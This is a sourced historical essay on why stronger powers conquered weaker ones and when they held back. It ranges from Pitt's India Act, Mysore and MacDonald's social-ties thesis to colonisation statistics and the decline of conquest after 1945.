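A subsidiary alliance gave the Company a particularly secure form of informal empire. The local ruler still paid much of the cost of governing, and he could hardly stop paying while the Company's troops were stationed in his country. Rulers accepted these alliances because they faced more urgent threats than the Company. The Nizam of Hyderabad considered himself the weakest of India's four great powers and feared that the Marathas would take over his state unless he had a firm ally.

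### Pitt's India Act and the Third Mysore War

Indian rulers often fought on the Company's side when they might have combined against it. Historians have usually called this short-sighted. Oak and Swamy (2012), in *Myopia or strategic behavior?*, studied the negotiations before the Third Mysore War of 1790–92 and concluded that the Marathas and the Nizam acted sensibly in their own interests when they helped the Company defeat Tipu Sultan.

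Their explanation is based on Pitt's India Act of 1784, a British law that declared conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and the policy" of the nation. It barred the governor-general from declaring war or making a military alliance without permission from London, unless an enemy had attacked or was preparing to attack British territory or an ally. Oak and Swamy argue that the Act eased the commitment problem by making the Company less likely to turn on its partners, so they could put more trust in its promises.

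A ruler choosing between two dangerous allies has to consider both their strength and how likely each is to betray him. Suppose the Nizam thought that a victorious Tipu would have a 50 per cent chance of attacking him, and a victorious Company a 20 per cent chance. He should then side with the Company unless its attack would harm him more than two and a half times as much as Tipu's. Oak and Swamy's earlier paper *Commitment and Conquest* (2009) argues that the Company's military strength could have united its rivals against it, but did not because each trusted the Company more than it trusted the others.

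Some of what happened before the war supports them. In *From 1787 to 1792*, James Grant Duff, a nineteenth-century historian of the Marathas, writes that the Maratha minister Nana Phadnavis offered the Company a defensive alliance against Tipu late in 1787. The governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, thought the offer extremely important to the safety of British India but declined it because of the Act. His refusal gave Indian rulers some evidence that the law constrained him. A modern biography, *History of Tipu Sultan*, maintains instead that Cornwallis himself tried to form a coalition against Tipu in October 1787.

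In 1789 Cornwallis got around the Act by sending the Nizam a letter that he declared as binding as a treaty. It promised the Nizam troops on request, as long as he did not use them against the Company's allies. The letter listed these allies and left out Tipu, who understandably took it as an alliance against him. That December Tipu attacked Travancore, a state under British protection, which gave Cornwallis a legal ground for war.

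The Marathas and the Nizam bargained hard before they fought. They agreed to send 25,000 cavalry in return for equal shares of most of the conquests. The Nizam delayed signing for a month in the hope of a British guarantee against the Marathas, his own allies. The Marathas let Tipu's envoys stay in Poona until August 1790, hoping he would pay them to remain neutral. These look like calculated moves. Tipu lost half his territory in the peace of 1792, and the allies took their shares.

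The Act cannot explain what Indian rulers did before 1784. The Marathas, Mysore and Hyderabad joined forces against the Company around 1780, which fits Oak and Swamy's argument, but the coalition soon broke up. Gandhi's *Modern South India* relates that when the French commander Bussy considered reviving the idea in 1783, the Indian powers had no interest in allying with one another. They therefore distrusted each other before the Act, which at most gave them a better reason to prefer the Company.

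The Act also made the Company a less dependable protector. When the Marathas attacked the Nizam in 1795, the cautious governor-general Sir John Shore refused to help him. The Nizam lost badly and began to rely more on battalions under French officers. Oak and Swamy's 2010 version of *Commitment and Conquest* accepts that the Company's credibility was imperfect but still calls it essential to the Company's success.

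### Wellesley expands anyway

Parliament repeated the ban on conquest in 1793. Richard Wellesley arrived as governor-general in 1798 and began the fastest expansion so far. According to Bennell's *Governors General of India, Part I*, Wellesley set out to make Britain the paramount power in India.

The law allowed war against an enemy who was preparing to attack, and Tipu's dealings with the French provided evidence that he was. Britain was at war with France when he sent envoys to the French island of Mauritius to propose an alliance against the British. In January 1798 the island's governor publicly called for volunteers to fight for Mysore, though few came. *History of Tipu Sultan* objects that an independent ruler was entitled to choose his allies and that Wellesley had no right to invade. In 1799 troops of the Company and the Nizam stormed Tipu's capital and killed him. Wellesley restored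 an earlier dynasty to a smaller Mysore. History Home's *British India* notes that Mysore had to pay for British troops and that the governor-general could take over its administration if he thought it necessary.

Wellesley then used subsidiary alliances against friends as well as enemies. According to *The Marquess Wellesley K.G. in India 1798-1805*, a treaty of October 1800 raised the Company's force in Hyderabad to 10,000 men, and the Nizam paid for it by handing over all the land he had just gained from Mysore. Awadh lost half its territory the next year. In 1802 a rival Maratha chief drove the Peshwa out of Poona. The Peshwa accepted British troops in return for being restored to his throne, and war with the other chiefs followed in 1803.

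The *Administration* chapter notes that the Company's territory grew faster after Parliament took control and banned conquest than it had under the merchants. It attributes this to natural forces that no law could stop, a convenient view for a defender of the empire. Wellesley's ambition is a simpler explanation. He had a large army, a war with France to justify using it, and superiors months away by sea. They recalled him in 1805, partly because his wars had cost so much.

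The rulers who trusted the Company in 1790 relied on a law that a later governor-general could interpret loosely. They could not have known who would hold that office eight years later, so their choice was not foolish. The Company abolished the Peshwa's office in 1818, after a last war, but the Nizam's family ruled Hyderabad under British protection until after the British left India in 1947.

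## Paired comparisons of societies that fell and societies that held out

Mysore and Hyderabad were neighbours that faced the East India Company in the same years. Tipu Sultan of Mysore lost his kingdom and his life, while the Nizam's family kept the throne of Hyderabad. The philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the logic of comparing such pairs in 1843. If two cases differ in only one circumstance, and an outcome occurs in only one of them, that circumstance is at least part of the cause.

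Real societies never match so closely. Mysore and Hyderabad had different rulers, revenues and enemies, and any of these differences might explain why only one survived. Luck can also produce a contrast. If two states each have an even chance of falling, whatever their institutions, then in half of all such pairs one will fall and the other survive. A researcher who checks ten irrelevant features, each with an even chance of differing, will find about five differences and could mistake any of them for the cause.

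Historians also know the result before they start comparing, so they may give more weight to the quarrels of a fallen state than to those of a survivor. The cases are not independent either, since Pizarro learned from Cortés and Japanese officials studied China's defeats. Comparing several targets of the same conqueror in the same period removes some of these problems, because the conqueror's weapons and government stay roughly the same.

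### MacDonald's two kinds of ties

In *Networks of Domination* (2014), MacDonald made such comparisons to find out why some nineteenth-century European conquests were easy and others ruinous. His answer depends on what he calls social ties, both between the outsider and local elites and among those elites. A tie is strong if it involves large, lasting exchanges in both directions. Ties are dense if they include many influential people.

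An outsider learns through years of trade or diplomacy which local people are reliable and useful. These ties also make the outsider's promises more believable, which eases the commitment problem. An outsider who arrives without them can still buy help, but cannot easily tell a dependable ally from an opportunist. Ties among local elites make conquest harder, because people who already deal with one another can more easily agree on a common cause and share the burden of fighting.

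He tested this on British campaigns in India from 1798 to 1805, southern Africa from 1842 to 1854 and Nigeria from 1884 to 1897, comparing three states within India and several chiefdoms within Africa. The roundtable by McAllister and colleagues discusses some of the evidence. When the ruler of Awadh died in 1797, members of his family competed for British support. A later nawab often complained to the British resident that he did not know what was happening outside his capital, though he may have had tactical reasons for saying so. In southern Africa, migration had created new communities from which the British could choose allies. New British agents on the Eastern Cape frontier often struggled to get on with chiefs who had worked well with their predecessors, which suggests that personal trust mattered as well as advantage.

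MacDonald thinks historians exaggerate European military superiority, which would in any case predict success everywhere. The best regiments and equipment usually stayed in Europe, and armies on other continents were hard to supply. Local fighters knew the ground and could avoid open battle. He also rejects political will as an explanation, since ministers, generals, missionaries and merchants all wanted different things, and nobody can combine their wishes into one measure. A government with no will to conquer would presumably not have attacked, so a lack of will explains few defeats.

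In MacDonald's fourth case, the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States defeated Saddam Hussein's army quickly with almost no ties to people inside the country. It then had trouble finding reliable Iraqis for the new police, army and ministries, and relied on exiles who had lost touch with the country. Violence fell after it began paying Sunni tribal leaders in Anbar province in September 2006. An invader with a large enough military advantage may therefore not need local ties until the fighting is over. MacDonald later extended his approach from conquest to rule in *Embedded authority* (2017), which describes how dominant states govern by taking over or sharing the authority of intermediaries.

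### Which comes first, the ties or the conquest?

The three reviewers in the roundtable agreed that local people mattered, but each doubted part of MacDonald's explanation. Adria Lawrence pointed out that his own African cases include alliances the British made during the conquest. Cortés is a clearer example, since he had never heard of Tlaxcala before 1519 and won its support within weeks of fighting it. In Bengal, by contrast, the bankers who plotted with Clive had done business with Europeans for decades. Old ties therefore seem helpful but unnecessary, at least when a local group already fears another enemy more than the outsider.

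Lawrence also questioned how much MacDonald's collaborators could contribute. He describes them as often isolated or vulnerable within their own societies. Such people have the most reason to help an invader but the fewest soldiers and the least authority to offer. MacDonald replied that they may still provide material help, even if they cannot make foreign rule look legitimate.

Her example of Morocco shows how a conqueror can create the divisions it later uses. In 1904 a bandit named Raisuni kidnapped a group of Europeans and demanded control of Tangier. The sultan objected that this would break up his territory, but France insisted that he give in. French loans on harsh terms had already weakened him by taking away his control of customs revenue. France later argued that Morocco had become ungovernable and needed a protector. A measure of Moroccan fragmentation taken just before the French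 takeover would therefore partly reflect French policy. MacDonald agreed that this happens but added that a clever ruler can also use foreign contacts to strengthen his hold on a country. He maintained that most collaborators had dealt with the conqueror long before anyone planned a conquest.

None of MacDonald's cases supports Lawrence's point that a united elite can also surrender together. But MacDonald chose his cases from one empire, and Lawrence thought that united societies might be rare among the targets of conquest.

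Peter Liberman accepted that fragmentation mattered but doubted that a lack of ties caused it. The princes of Awadh knew each other intimately and still fought over the throne. Rivalry may have destroyed their ties, and a strong ruler who could punish private deals with foreigners may have mattered more than trust. He also noted that the British conquered the divided communities of the Niger Delta despite having few ties there, which suggests that fragmentation was the more important of MacDonald's two conditions. MacDonald answered that ties carry money, kinship and authority as well as information, and that long dealings can give people shared interests.

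Michael Neiberg, a military historian, complained that MacDonald had replaced one single-cause explanation with another. He pointed out that Britain had many friends in North America in the 1770s, among southern loyalists, Canadians and Native American nations, and still lost the thirteen colonies. MacDonald replied by citing the British defeat at Saratoga in 1777, where General Burgoyne marched far from his base, never received the loyalist help he expected, and lost his Native American auxiliaries at the first sign of trouble. The reply is plausible, but it comes close to judging the strength of Britain's ties by whether its allies turned up.

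Neiberg's other example was the Opium Wars, in which Britain twice defeated China with few local allies. MacDonald pointed to China's internal rebellions, above all the Taiping Rebellion, but that began in 1850, eight years after the first war ended, so it can help explain only the second. He was more persuasive about why Britain's victories led to informal empire instead of annexation, apart from Hong Kong and a little land beside it. European firms depended on Chinese middlemen and struggled to extend their reach beyond the treaty ports.

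Liberman's objection about timing is the hardest for MacDonald to answer, and he did not answer it in the roundtable. Nearly half of all such conquests since 1815 happened in the 1880s and 1890s. European armies had just acquired much better rifles, which spread only slowly to Africa and Asia. It is difficult to think of a change in social ties that happened on several continents in the same twenty years. Weapons may therefore explain when conquest became common, with social ties and divisions explaining which targets were easy to conquer.

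### Ethiopia, Siam and Japan

Ethiopia defeated Italy at Adwa in March 1896. The emperor Menelik II brought about 100,000 men, most of them with firearms, against fewer than 20,000 Italian and Eritrean troops. MacDonald used the victory as evidence against military superiority as an explanation for conquest. Liberman thinks it supports that explanation, because Menelik had collected an unusually large stock of modern rifles.

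But Menelik had unity as well as rifles. Italian officials had courted Mangasha, the lord of the northern region of Tigray, as a rival to the emperor, and hoped that other nobles would desert once an invasion began. Instead Mangasha submitted to Menelik and fought beside him, and two Tigrayan lords who had sided with Italy joined Menelik shortly before the battle. We therefore cannot tell from Adwa whether rifles or unity mattered more. Samori Touré, who built an empire in West Africa, had thousands of modern rifles and smiths who could copy them, but his subjects rose against him in 1888 while he was at war with a neighbouring kingdom. The French captured him in 1898. His defeat suggests that rifles were not enough, but a single case is weak evidence, and he did hold out for 16 years.

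Ethiopia's success was also temporary. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, took the capital the next year and ruled until 1941. Ethiopia therefore counts as a society that held out only in a study that ends before 1936.

Siam, now Thailand, and neighbouring Burma were both Buddhist kingdoms with weak control over their distant provinces. Britain took Burma in three wars between 1824 and 1885, while Siam never became a colony. Siam's King Mongkut signed a treaty in 1855 that gave British merchants low customs duties and exempted British subjects from Siamese courts. His son Chulalongkorn replaced hereditary provincial lords with salaried officials. Siam still lost much of its outer territory. France sent gunboats to Bangkok in 1893 and took the land east of the Mekong, and Britain acquired four Malay states in 1909.

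Burma fell to Britain while Siam stayed independent, although both kingdoms had reformed. Burma's King Mindon introduced salaries for officials, bought steamships and sent missions to Europe. The kingdoms differed more clearly in location. Burma bordered British India, whose officials quarrelled with it over the frontier and feared a French foothold there. Siam lay between British and French territory, and in 1896 the two powers agreed to leave its central river basin alone. Siamese diplomats made good use of the rivalry between Britain and France, but they were helped by a location that Burma lacked.

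Japan fits less well with the idea that division invites conquest. When American warships arrived in 1853, the country consisted of more than 250 domains under a military ruler, the shogun. Civil war broke out in 1868. France had sent officers to train the shogun's army, and British diplomats were on good terms with his enemies, so each side had a potential foreign backer. Bengal had fallen in much the same situation. But the last shogun gave up after a short campaign instead of asking for French troops, and elites on the two sides used their ties to arrange the surrender. The new government abolished the domains in 1871.

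Foreign restraint probably also helped Japan survive. The treaties of 1858 had already given the Western powers trade and legal privileges, and Britain declared itself neutral in the civil war. Since nobody tried to conquer Japan, its survival is not evidence of how well a divided Japan would have resisted, and the case is more useful for explaining why powers attack than why they win.

### A capital to capture

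The American cases seem to contradict the usual view that fragmented societies are easier to conquer. The two most centralised empires in the Americas collapsed quickly, while people without a central state fought off the Spaniards for generations. Country Studies' *Precolumbian Civilizations* notes that nobody ruled all of what is now Chile. The Incas built forts in its central valley but failed to control the Mapuche farther south, despite attempts in 1460 and 1491.

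The Spaniards at first had more success and founded several towns in Mapuche country. In 1553 the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor at the fort of Tucapel. As Americas Quarterly recounts, they forced the Spaniards to abandon all but one of their settlements there, and Lautaro, a war leader and former Spanish captive, marched on Santiago. Reinforcements from Peru restored the Spanish position five years later. In 1598 a raiding party killed another governor as he slept in his camp, and within a few years Spain had lost every town south of the river Biobío. It agreed to a frontier there in 1641. The Mapuche stayed independent until the Chilean army conquered them in the 1880s.

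They had given up frontal attacks for ambushes and begun using horses. The lack of a capital also helped them, because no chief could surrender on behalf of the others. Suppose one invader has a 50 per cent chance of seizing a capital and with it a whole empire. Another who has to beat ten independent communities, with a 90 per cent chance against each, has only about a 35 per cent chance of beating them all, and that assumes none revolts while the army is busy elsewhere.

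A centralised empire was also worth more to a conqueror. The Incas and the Mexica already had officials, storehouses and subjects used to paying tribute. Whoever replaced the ruler could take over much of this system and govern at a fairly low cost. The Spaniards found nothing comparable in southern Chile, where the Crown had to pay for a permanent frontier army with money from Peru.

The Maya record fits this only in part. In 1524 Pedro de Alvarado defeated the K'iche' kingdom in the Guatemalan highlands within a few months, with help from its rivals, the Kaqchikel. The Spaniards needed from 1527 to 1546 to conquer Yucatán, which was split into well over a dozen small states, even though some Maya rulers sided with them. The last Maya kingdom, on a lake island deep in the forest, did not fall until 1697. It was a small state with its own capital, and it probably survived so long because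 it was remote and had little that the Spaniards wanted.

Distinguishing centralisation from unity makes these cases easier to reconcile. An empire can have one capital and one tribute system while its nobles and subjects hate each other.

| Society | Was there a centre to take over? | Did its leaders act together? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexica empire, 1519–21 | Yes | No | Capital fell in two years |
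| Inca empire, 1532 | Yes | No | Ruler captured at once; last Inca state fell in 1572 |
| Bengal, 1757 | Yes | No | Company installed its own nawab |
| Niger Delta, 1884–97 | No | No | Britain took control |
| Mapuche, from 1553 | No | Increasingly | Independent until the 1880s |
| Ethiopia, 1896 | Partly | Yes | Italy defeated |

The societies most exposed to rapid conquest had a centre worth capturing and leaders who would not defend it together. The Mapuche had no such centre. They also became less fragmented during the war, as their communities formed larger and more lasting alliances, although some Mapuche fought on the Spanish side.

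Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and anyone who fills in the third column already knows who won, which could bias the entries. An Italian official in 1895 might well have classed Ethiopia as divided. Lawrence similarly suggested that outsiders with few local contacts may mistake their own lack of knowledge for fragmentation.

### Ports without hinterlands

While Cortés was fighting for Mexico, the Portuguese were already established around the Indian Ocean but had taken almost no inland territory. In *Gunboat Diplomacy*, Sharman argues that this was because Europeans had no general military superiority on land over Asian or African opponents until the late 1700s. They had an edge at sea, thanks to guns that could sink ships, hulls built for the Atlantic and rigging that let them sail closer to the wind, but they lost much of it in rivers and near the shore.

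Even at sea, Europeans gained control largely because Asian rulers seldom fought them for it. Most of these rulers taxed land and left the ocean to merchants, although Asian states could mount far larger expeditions than any European power. Ming China sent up to 26,000 soldiers and sailors at a time as far as Arabia and East Africa between 1405 and 1433, and Japan moved more than 100,000 troops to Korea in the 1590s. The Portuguese made ships buy passes and plundered or sank those without one. In 1518 their king received more revenue from spices than from the whole of Portugal, which gave him little reason to pay for an inland war.

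Afonso de Albuquerque, one of Kokotajlo's three examples of easy conquest, took the ports of Goa in 1510, Melaka in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515, but failed to take the port of Aden in 1513. He attacked all four from the sea. His men were less dominant once they left their ships, according to *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century* (de Jesus, 2021). When Albuquerque tried to recover a fort near Goa in 1512, naval gunfire had little effect on it, and he had to win a battle on land with trained formations of pikemen and gunners.

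Some famous Portuguese victories were less lopsided than they first appear. Chroniclers wrote that about 100 Portuguese held the port of Cochin against 80,000 men in 1504. De Jesus reports that the attackers probably numbered 5,000 at most and had to advance through narrow gaps between rivers and swamps. The Cochin ruler's small army also fought beside the Portuguese.

Any lead the Portuguese had on land soon narrowed. In 1546 an official reported more than 130 smuggled Portuguese cannon in the kingdoms around Cochin, all bearing the royal arms. The next year Governor João de Castro landed near Broach in Gujarat with about 1,800 men and met a sultan with some 5,000, including cavalry, artillery and war elephants. The Gujaratis retreated to draw him away from his boats. Castro saw the trap and went back to the shore, where the sultan chose not to attack. Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient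 was very steep here, since a short march inland cancelled the Portuguese advantage.

The Portuguese stopped at the coast mostly because they had no decisive advantage over Gujarat or the Mughal empire, not out of restraint. They did have one over many merchants and some ports. Sharman argues that Europeans did not fight overseas as they did at home, though the pike formations of Albuquerque and Castro are a partial exception. De Jesus nevertheless agrees with Sharman that the Portuguese succeeded by holding coastal strongpoints among divided states.

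De Jesus sees little value in comparing the Portuguese with the Spaniards in America, because the settings were so different. Cortés and Pizarro led private expeditions against people who had never seen guns. This difference weakens Kokotajlo's argument from three successes so close together, since Albuquerque's success was of another kind. But the comparison still shows that weapons and cunning alone cannot explain the empires, because Iberian soldiers of the same generation, with similar weapons, took empires in America and harbours in Asia. The Asian opponents' cavalry and cannon may explain the difference, but so may the money to be made from trade.

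### The Dutch lose Taiwan

The Dutch East India Company went further than the Portuguese and governed part of Taiwan from the 1620s. It lost the colony to Zheng Chenggong, known in Europe as Koxinga, a commander loyal to China's fallen Ming dynasty. The new Qing dynasty had driven him back to the coast, and he needed a base. He landed on 30 April 1661 with at least 20,000 experienced troops, and believed the main Dutch stronghold, Fort Zeelandia, held fewer than 1,000 men.

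A Dutch captain led about 240 musketeers against part of this army, telling them that the Chinese could not bear the smell of gunpowder. Only about 80 got back to the fort (Bryan 2012, *How the Dutch Lost Taiwan*). The fort was a much better defence. Its projecting corners let the garrison fire along every wall, and Zheng's first assault failed badly. He then blockaded the fort, and the siege lasted nine months.

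Historians used to credit Zheng Chenggong's eventual success to Hans Radij, a drunken sergeant who deserted in December 1661 and supposedly revealed that taking a small hilltop fort was the key to taking the larger one. Andrade (2008), in *Did Zheng Chenggong Need a Drunk German's Help*, found that Zheng had known this from the start and pressed the attack after hearing that the Dutch might get help from the Qing. Andrade's later book *Lost Colony* (2011), as Bryan describes it, gives the deserter more credit for explaining what siege works Zheng needed. On either account, the fort gave the Dutch a real advantage, but an able opponent could learn to overcome it within a year.

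The Dutch had also lost their local allies. Their colony depended on Chinese settlers who grew sugar and rice, and higher taxes turned many of them against the company, according to Not Even Past. Hundreds pledged loyalty to Zheng before he arrived, then met him on the beach with wagons of weapons. His family had traded with Taiwan for decades, so he had the kind of ties that MacDonald considers decisive, though his force was large enough that he might have won without them.

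Dutch ships could have done more to offset those numbers in deep water, but the bay beside the fort was so shallow that most of them had to anchor outside it, while Chinese junks sailed in easily. A relief fleet arrived in August 1661, but bad weather and tides kept its commander from landing for three weeks. The Dutch surrendered in February 1662, and Zheng's family ruled in Taiwan until the Qing took the island in 1683.

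## Statistics on which countries were colonised and how often conquest occurs

To measure how often stronger powers conquer weaker ones, researchers need a list that includes the countries nobody conquered, rather than a comparison of a few societies. In a 2012 working paper, *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization*, Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein tried to explain which countries outside Europe became Western European colonies, and when. They covered 111 countries, which hold about 95 per cent of the world's population outside Europe. Western Europeans colonised 92 of them, but not the other 19.

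### Measuring colonisation and early development

A country counts as colonised in this study if one of eight Western European states ruled most of its present territory at some time between 1462 and 1945. Indirect rule through a local prince counts, but a sphere of influence does not, so Siam and China are among the 19 countries classed as not colonised. Taiwan is also among them because the Dutch held only part of it. The date of colonisation is the first year Europeans effectively ruled at least a fifth of the country's present territory, which gives 1521 for Mexico, 1533 for Peru and 1765 for India.

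The researchers used three measures of how developed each country was before Europeans arrived, none of which depends on who later won. The first, state history, is a score from 0 to 1 based on whether a government above the level of a tribe existed between AD 1 and 1500, whether that government was local or foreign, and how much of the present country it covered. The second is the number of years since people there began to get most of their food from farming. The third is an index of technology in 1500, which includes writing, ploughs, steel and firearms.

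| Average | Colonised before 1842 | Colonised in 1842 or later | Never colonised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of countries | 39 | 54 | 18 |
| Technology in 1500 (0 to 1) | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| State history (0 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Years since farming began | 3,050 | 4,090 | 6,960 |

The dividing year is the year Britain took Hong Kong. These averages count one more country as colonised than the rest of the study does.

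### Who became a colony, and when

Averages can be misleading because countries with a long history of farming may also have been far from Europe or hard to reach. Ertan and colleagues therefore used regressions to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant.

An extra 1,000 years of farming lowered the odds of colonisation by about 30 per cent. For a country that otherwise had a 90 per cent chance of becoming a colony, that would reduce the chance to 86 per cent, and an extra 4,000 years, roughly the gap between the first and last columns of the table, would reduce it to 69 per cent. State history and technology also lowered the odds, though the evidence for each was weaker. When all three measures were in the same regression, only farming had a clear effect of its own. The three are so closely related that the data cannot really show which of them protected a country.

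Countries farther from Europe were also less likely to be colonised. Each extra 1,000 nautical miles of sailing from the tip of Brittany cut the odds by about a quarter. A mile overland had 11 to 16 times the effect of a mile by sea, which is close to some estimates of how much more land transport cost before railways. Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient would predict this, although distance may also have reduced Europeans' interest in a place. Countries farther from the equator were less likely to become colonies, while malaria had no clear effect.

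Early development, geography and malaria together explain about 56 per cent of the variation in which countries became colonies, by the study's measure of fit. Early development alone explains about 25 per cent, but geography and malaria explain 51 per cent without it, so adding it improves the fit by only about five points. Much of what early development seems to explain could equally be the effect of location.

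The 92 colonies in the study were colonised around 1770 on average. Other things being equal, a country that scored 0.1 higher on technology in 1500 became a colony about 23 years later, and an extra 1,000 nautical miles of distance added about nine years. An increase in malaria of one standard deviation, a measure of the typical difference between countries, went with a delay of about 80 years, which fits the late conquest of tropical Africa.

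All the factors together explain 47 per cent of the variation in colonisation dates. Early development alone explains 22 per cent, but only 7 per cent among the colonies of Africa and Asia. Much of the pattern in dates therefore probably arises because Europeans mostly colonised the Americas early and the Old World late.

The published version, *Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016), again found that countries with older farming, older states and better technology were less likely to become colonies, and became colonies later if they did. The result held with other measures of development and after correcting for the fact that only colonised countries have a date of colonisation. Distance, disease and latitude still mattered, and they fit the full list of countries better than early development did. But their effects depended more on which countries were in the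 sample, so early development is the more dependable finding.

### What the regressions leave out

The study applies modern borders to five centuries of history. Chile counts as a colony from 1540, although the Mapuche held much of the south until the 1880s. Guatemala counts from 1524, although the last Maya kingdom survived in its northern forest until 1697. Mysore and Hyderabad have no entries of their own because they are now part of India, which counts as a colony from 1765, before Tipu Sultan came to the throne of Mysore. This is the survivorship problem that Waldner and Smith described.

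Many of the 19 countries that Western Europe did not colonise were conquered by other powers. Seven of them, including Georgia, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, fell to Russia, and Japan ruled Korea and Taiwan. The study also leaves out Ottoman rule, so Syria and Iraq become colonies only in 1920, when France and Britain took over. Ertan and colleagues repeated the analysis without the former Soviet countries, without five countries of the Levant, and without either group, and got broadly similar results. These checks support the findings on Western European colonisation but provide little evidence about conquest in general. Kazakhstan's distance from Brittany, for instance, does not measure how easily a Russian army could reach it.

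The regressions also combine the decision to attack, the chance of victory and the chance of keeping control afterwards. A country with an old state and good weapons might have stayed free because it repelled invaders, because nobody dared to attack it, or because Europeans could get what they wanted there by trade. The data do not measure local allies, divisions among the elite or the intentions of European governments. These omissions matter for Mexico and Peru, where well-organised states fell within a few years of contact. The researchers attribute those defeats to the lack of steel weapons, but their data could not separate that effect from the effects of Tlaxcalan soldiers fighting alongside the Spanish or of the Inca civil war.

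The 83 per cent of countries that became colonies is a total over 483 years, during which several powers could try again after a failure. It is not the chance that a European power with an advantage would use it. If every country had faced the same chance of colonisation every year, just under 0.4 per cent a year would have produced that total. The real chance varied enormously, and for much of the period Europeans had no decisive advantage over the large Asian states. Still, the calculation shows why a few decades of restraint are weak evidence that a stronger power will never attack.

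### The decline of conquest since 1945

Two lists of territorial expansion show a steep fall after 1945. *Inadvertent Expansion*, a book about conquests that governments did not order, cites the Territorial Change Data, a standard list of territory that changed hands. That list contains 210 conquests and annexations between 1816 and 1945 (1.6 a year) and 26 after 1945 (0.4 a year). The book's own list of expansion by great powers has 254 cases up to 1945 and only four since. It is longer than the standard list even though it covers only great powers, so the totals depend heavily on what one counts.

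A shortage of easy targets for the great powers can help explain why the scramble for Africa ended, but not why so little conquest followed decolonisation. Just before the Second World War, colonies, dependencies and dominions covered two fifths of the world's land, and former European colonies that were already independent covered another third. The end of the colonial empires then created dozens of new states, many with weak armies, but stronger countries seldom tried to annex them.

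Nuclear weapons are another possible explanation, since they make attacking a nuclear state or its close allies far more dangerous. They cannot directly explain why states refrain from conquering countries that have neither the weapons nor a nuclear protector. Economic change may have reduced the gains from conquest, because trade and investment now provide much of what conquerors used to take, and an economy based on knowledge is hard to loot. Liberman's finding that ruthless invaders profited from industrial societies counts against a simple version of this argument, though his cases come from before the internet. Better communications have also let governments stop their own officers from seizing land without orders.

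*The Return of Conquest?* (2022) instead attributes the fall in conquest mainly to a norm against taking territory by force. The United Nations Charter of 1945 prohibits using force against another state's territory, and Vanderbilt Law School's *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational to the World Order* credits American security commitments with upholding the ban. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, argues that nineteenth-century European law already limited conquest, even while European states were building empires.

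The norm, American power, nuclear weapons and economic change all grew in importance at about the same time, so we cannot tell from the fall in the total which of them caused it. The kinds of territory that states still seize are better evidence of the cause.

### Small seizures

Most counts of conquest include only successful ones. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) also counts failed attempts, and its results make the decline of conquest look much less complete. Attempts to take whole countries became rare, but attempts to take parts of them remained common. Before 1945, an attacker often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Since then, attackers have more often seized a small area quickly and hoped that its owner would not fight to get it back, a tactic known as a fait accompli. They have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and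 no garrison.

Altman found that seizures of small, weakly defended places had not declined, though they should have if a norm against taking territory were the main restraint. He concluded that states are avoiding war more than they are avoiding conquest, and that conquest declined because war did. A defender of the norm could reply that states choose empty islands and border posts because other governments would punish a more flagrant violation. That would explain the small targets, but it makes the norm hard to tell apart from fear of war.

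The gamble sometimes fails. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 without expecting Britain to send a fleet, and lost the war that followed. The land seized is also usually not worth much. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, found that neither its material value nor the ethnicity of its people explained most seizures since 1945. They suggest that military officers often seize territory to advance their careers, which would be another example of divided interests.

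Counts of annexed territory also miss some uses of overwhelming force. The United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003 but did not want to annex either country, so neither invasion appears in such counts. *The Return of Conquest?* treats both invasions as violent deaths of states that left the borders unchanged.

### The record up to 2026

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 broke the pattern of small seizures. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls it an outlier because Russia tried to capture an entire sovereign country. It warns that other powers may be more tempted to conquer if Russia keeps part of Ukraine, especially with international recognition. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in August 2025 that a settlement leaving Russia in control of much of the occupied land might be close. It also pointed to Chinese military bases on disputed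 reefs in the South China Sea, and to President Donald Trump's refusal to rule out taking Greenland and the Panama Canal by force.

Altman has since extended his data to 2024. According to New Books Network's summary of his *Taking Territory* (2026), he counts 175 attempts at conquest since 1918, or about 1.6 a year. This is not comparable with the identical rate of successful conquests and annexations between 1816 and 1945, because his count includes failures and many tiny places. He still finds that large conquests have become rare but small seizures have not.

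Whether the invasion of Ukraine will lead to more large conquests depends partly on how many borders are open to dispute. *Holding the World Together?* (Schultz, 2025) examines how recent events could unsettle borders. About 80 per cent of pairs of neighbouring states have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least 20 years ago, and new disputes are very rare after that long without one. Only 24 pairs, about 7 per cent, have a current dispute that has involved military force or threats in the past two decades. Schultz thinks fighting could well get worse in places like these. He considers a general reopening of settled borders the most dangerous outcome, but also the least likely.

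## Conquests made without orders from the capital

States sometimes gained territory through attacks that nobody in the capital had ordered. Lists of conquests usually don't show this, because they record which state gained the territory but not who ordered the attack. Hernán Cortés had no licence to conquer Mexico, and Richard Wellesley enlarged British India despite a law against conquest. To explain why a state used its advantage in such cases, we have to explain both why someone at the frontier attacked and why the government then kept the land.

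### The turbulent frontier

In 1960 the historian John Galbraith asked why the British Empire kept growing in India, Malaya and southern Africa during the nineteenth century, when governments in London generally wanted to avoid the expense. He attributed much of the growth to the "man on the spot", a governor or officer who had wide powers and slow contact with his superiors. This official had to keep order, but raids, refugees and wars among neighbours came from beyond the border, where he had no authority. Annexing the next strip of land dealt with the trouble for a while, but it also created a new border with new neighbours, and the trouble started again. Galbraith called this a "turbulent frontier".

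Prince Alexander Gorchakov, the Russian foreign minister, had described much the same thing in a memorandum for European governments in November 1864. *Inadvertent Expansion* quotes his view that Russia had to either leave its Central Asian frontier to "perpetual disturbance" or keep advancing at growing expense, and that "the greatest difficulty is to know when to stop". He wanted to reassure Britain, so he had a reason to make Russian conquests look involuntary. But he probably meant it, because three weeks earlier he had privately warned the tsar that an advance on the city of Tashkent would draw Russia into all the region's wars.

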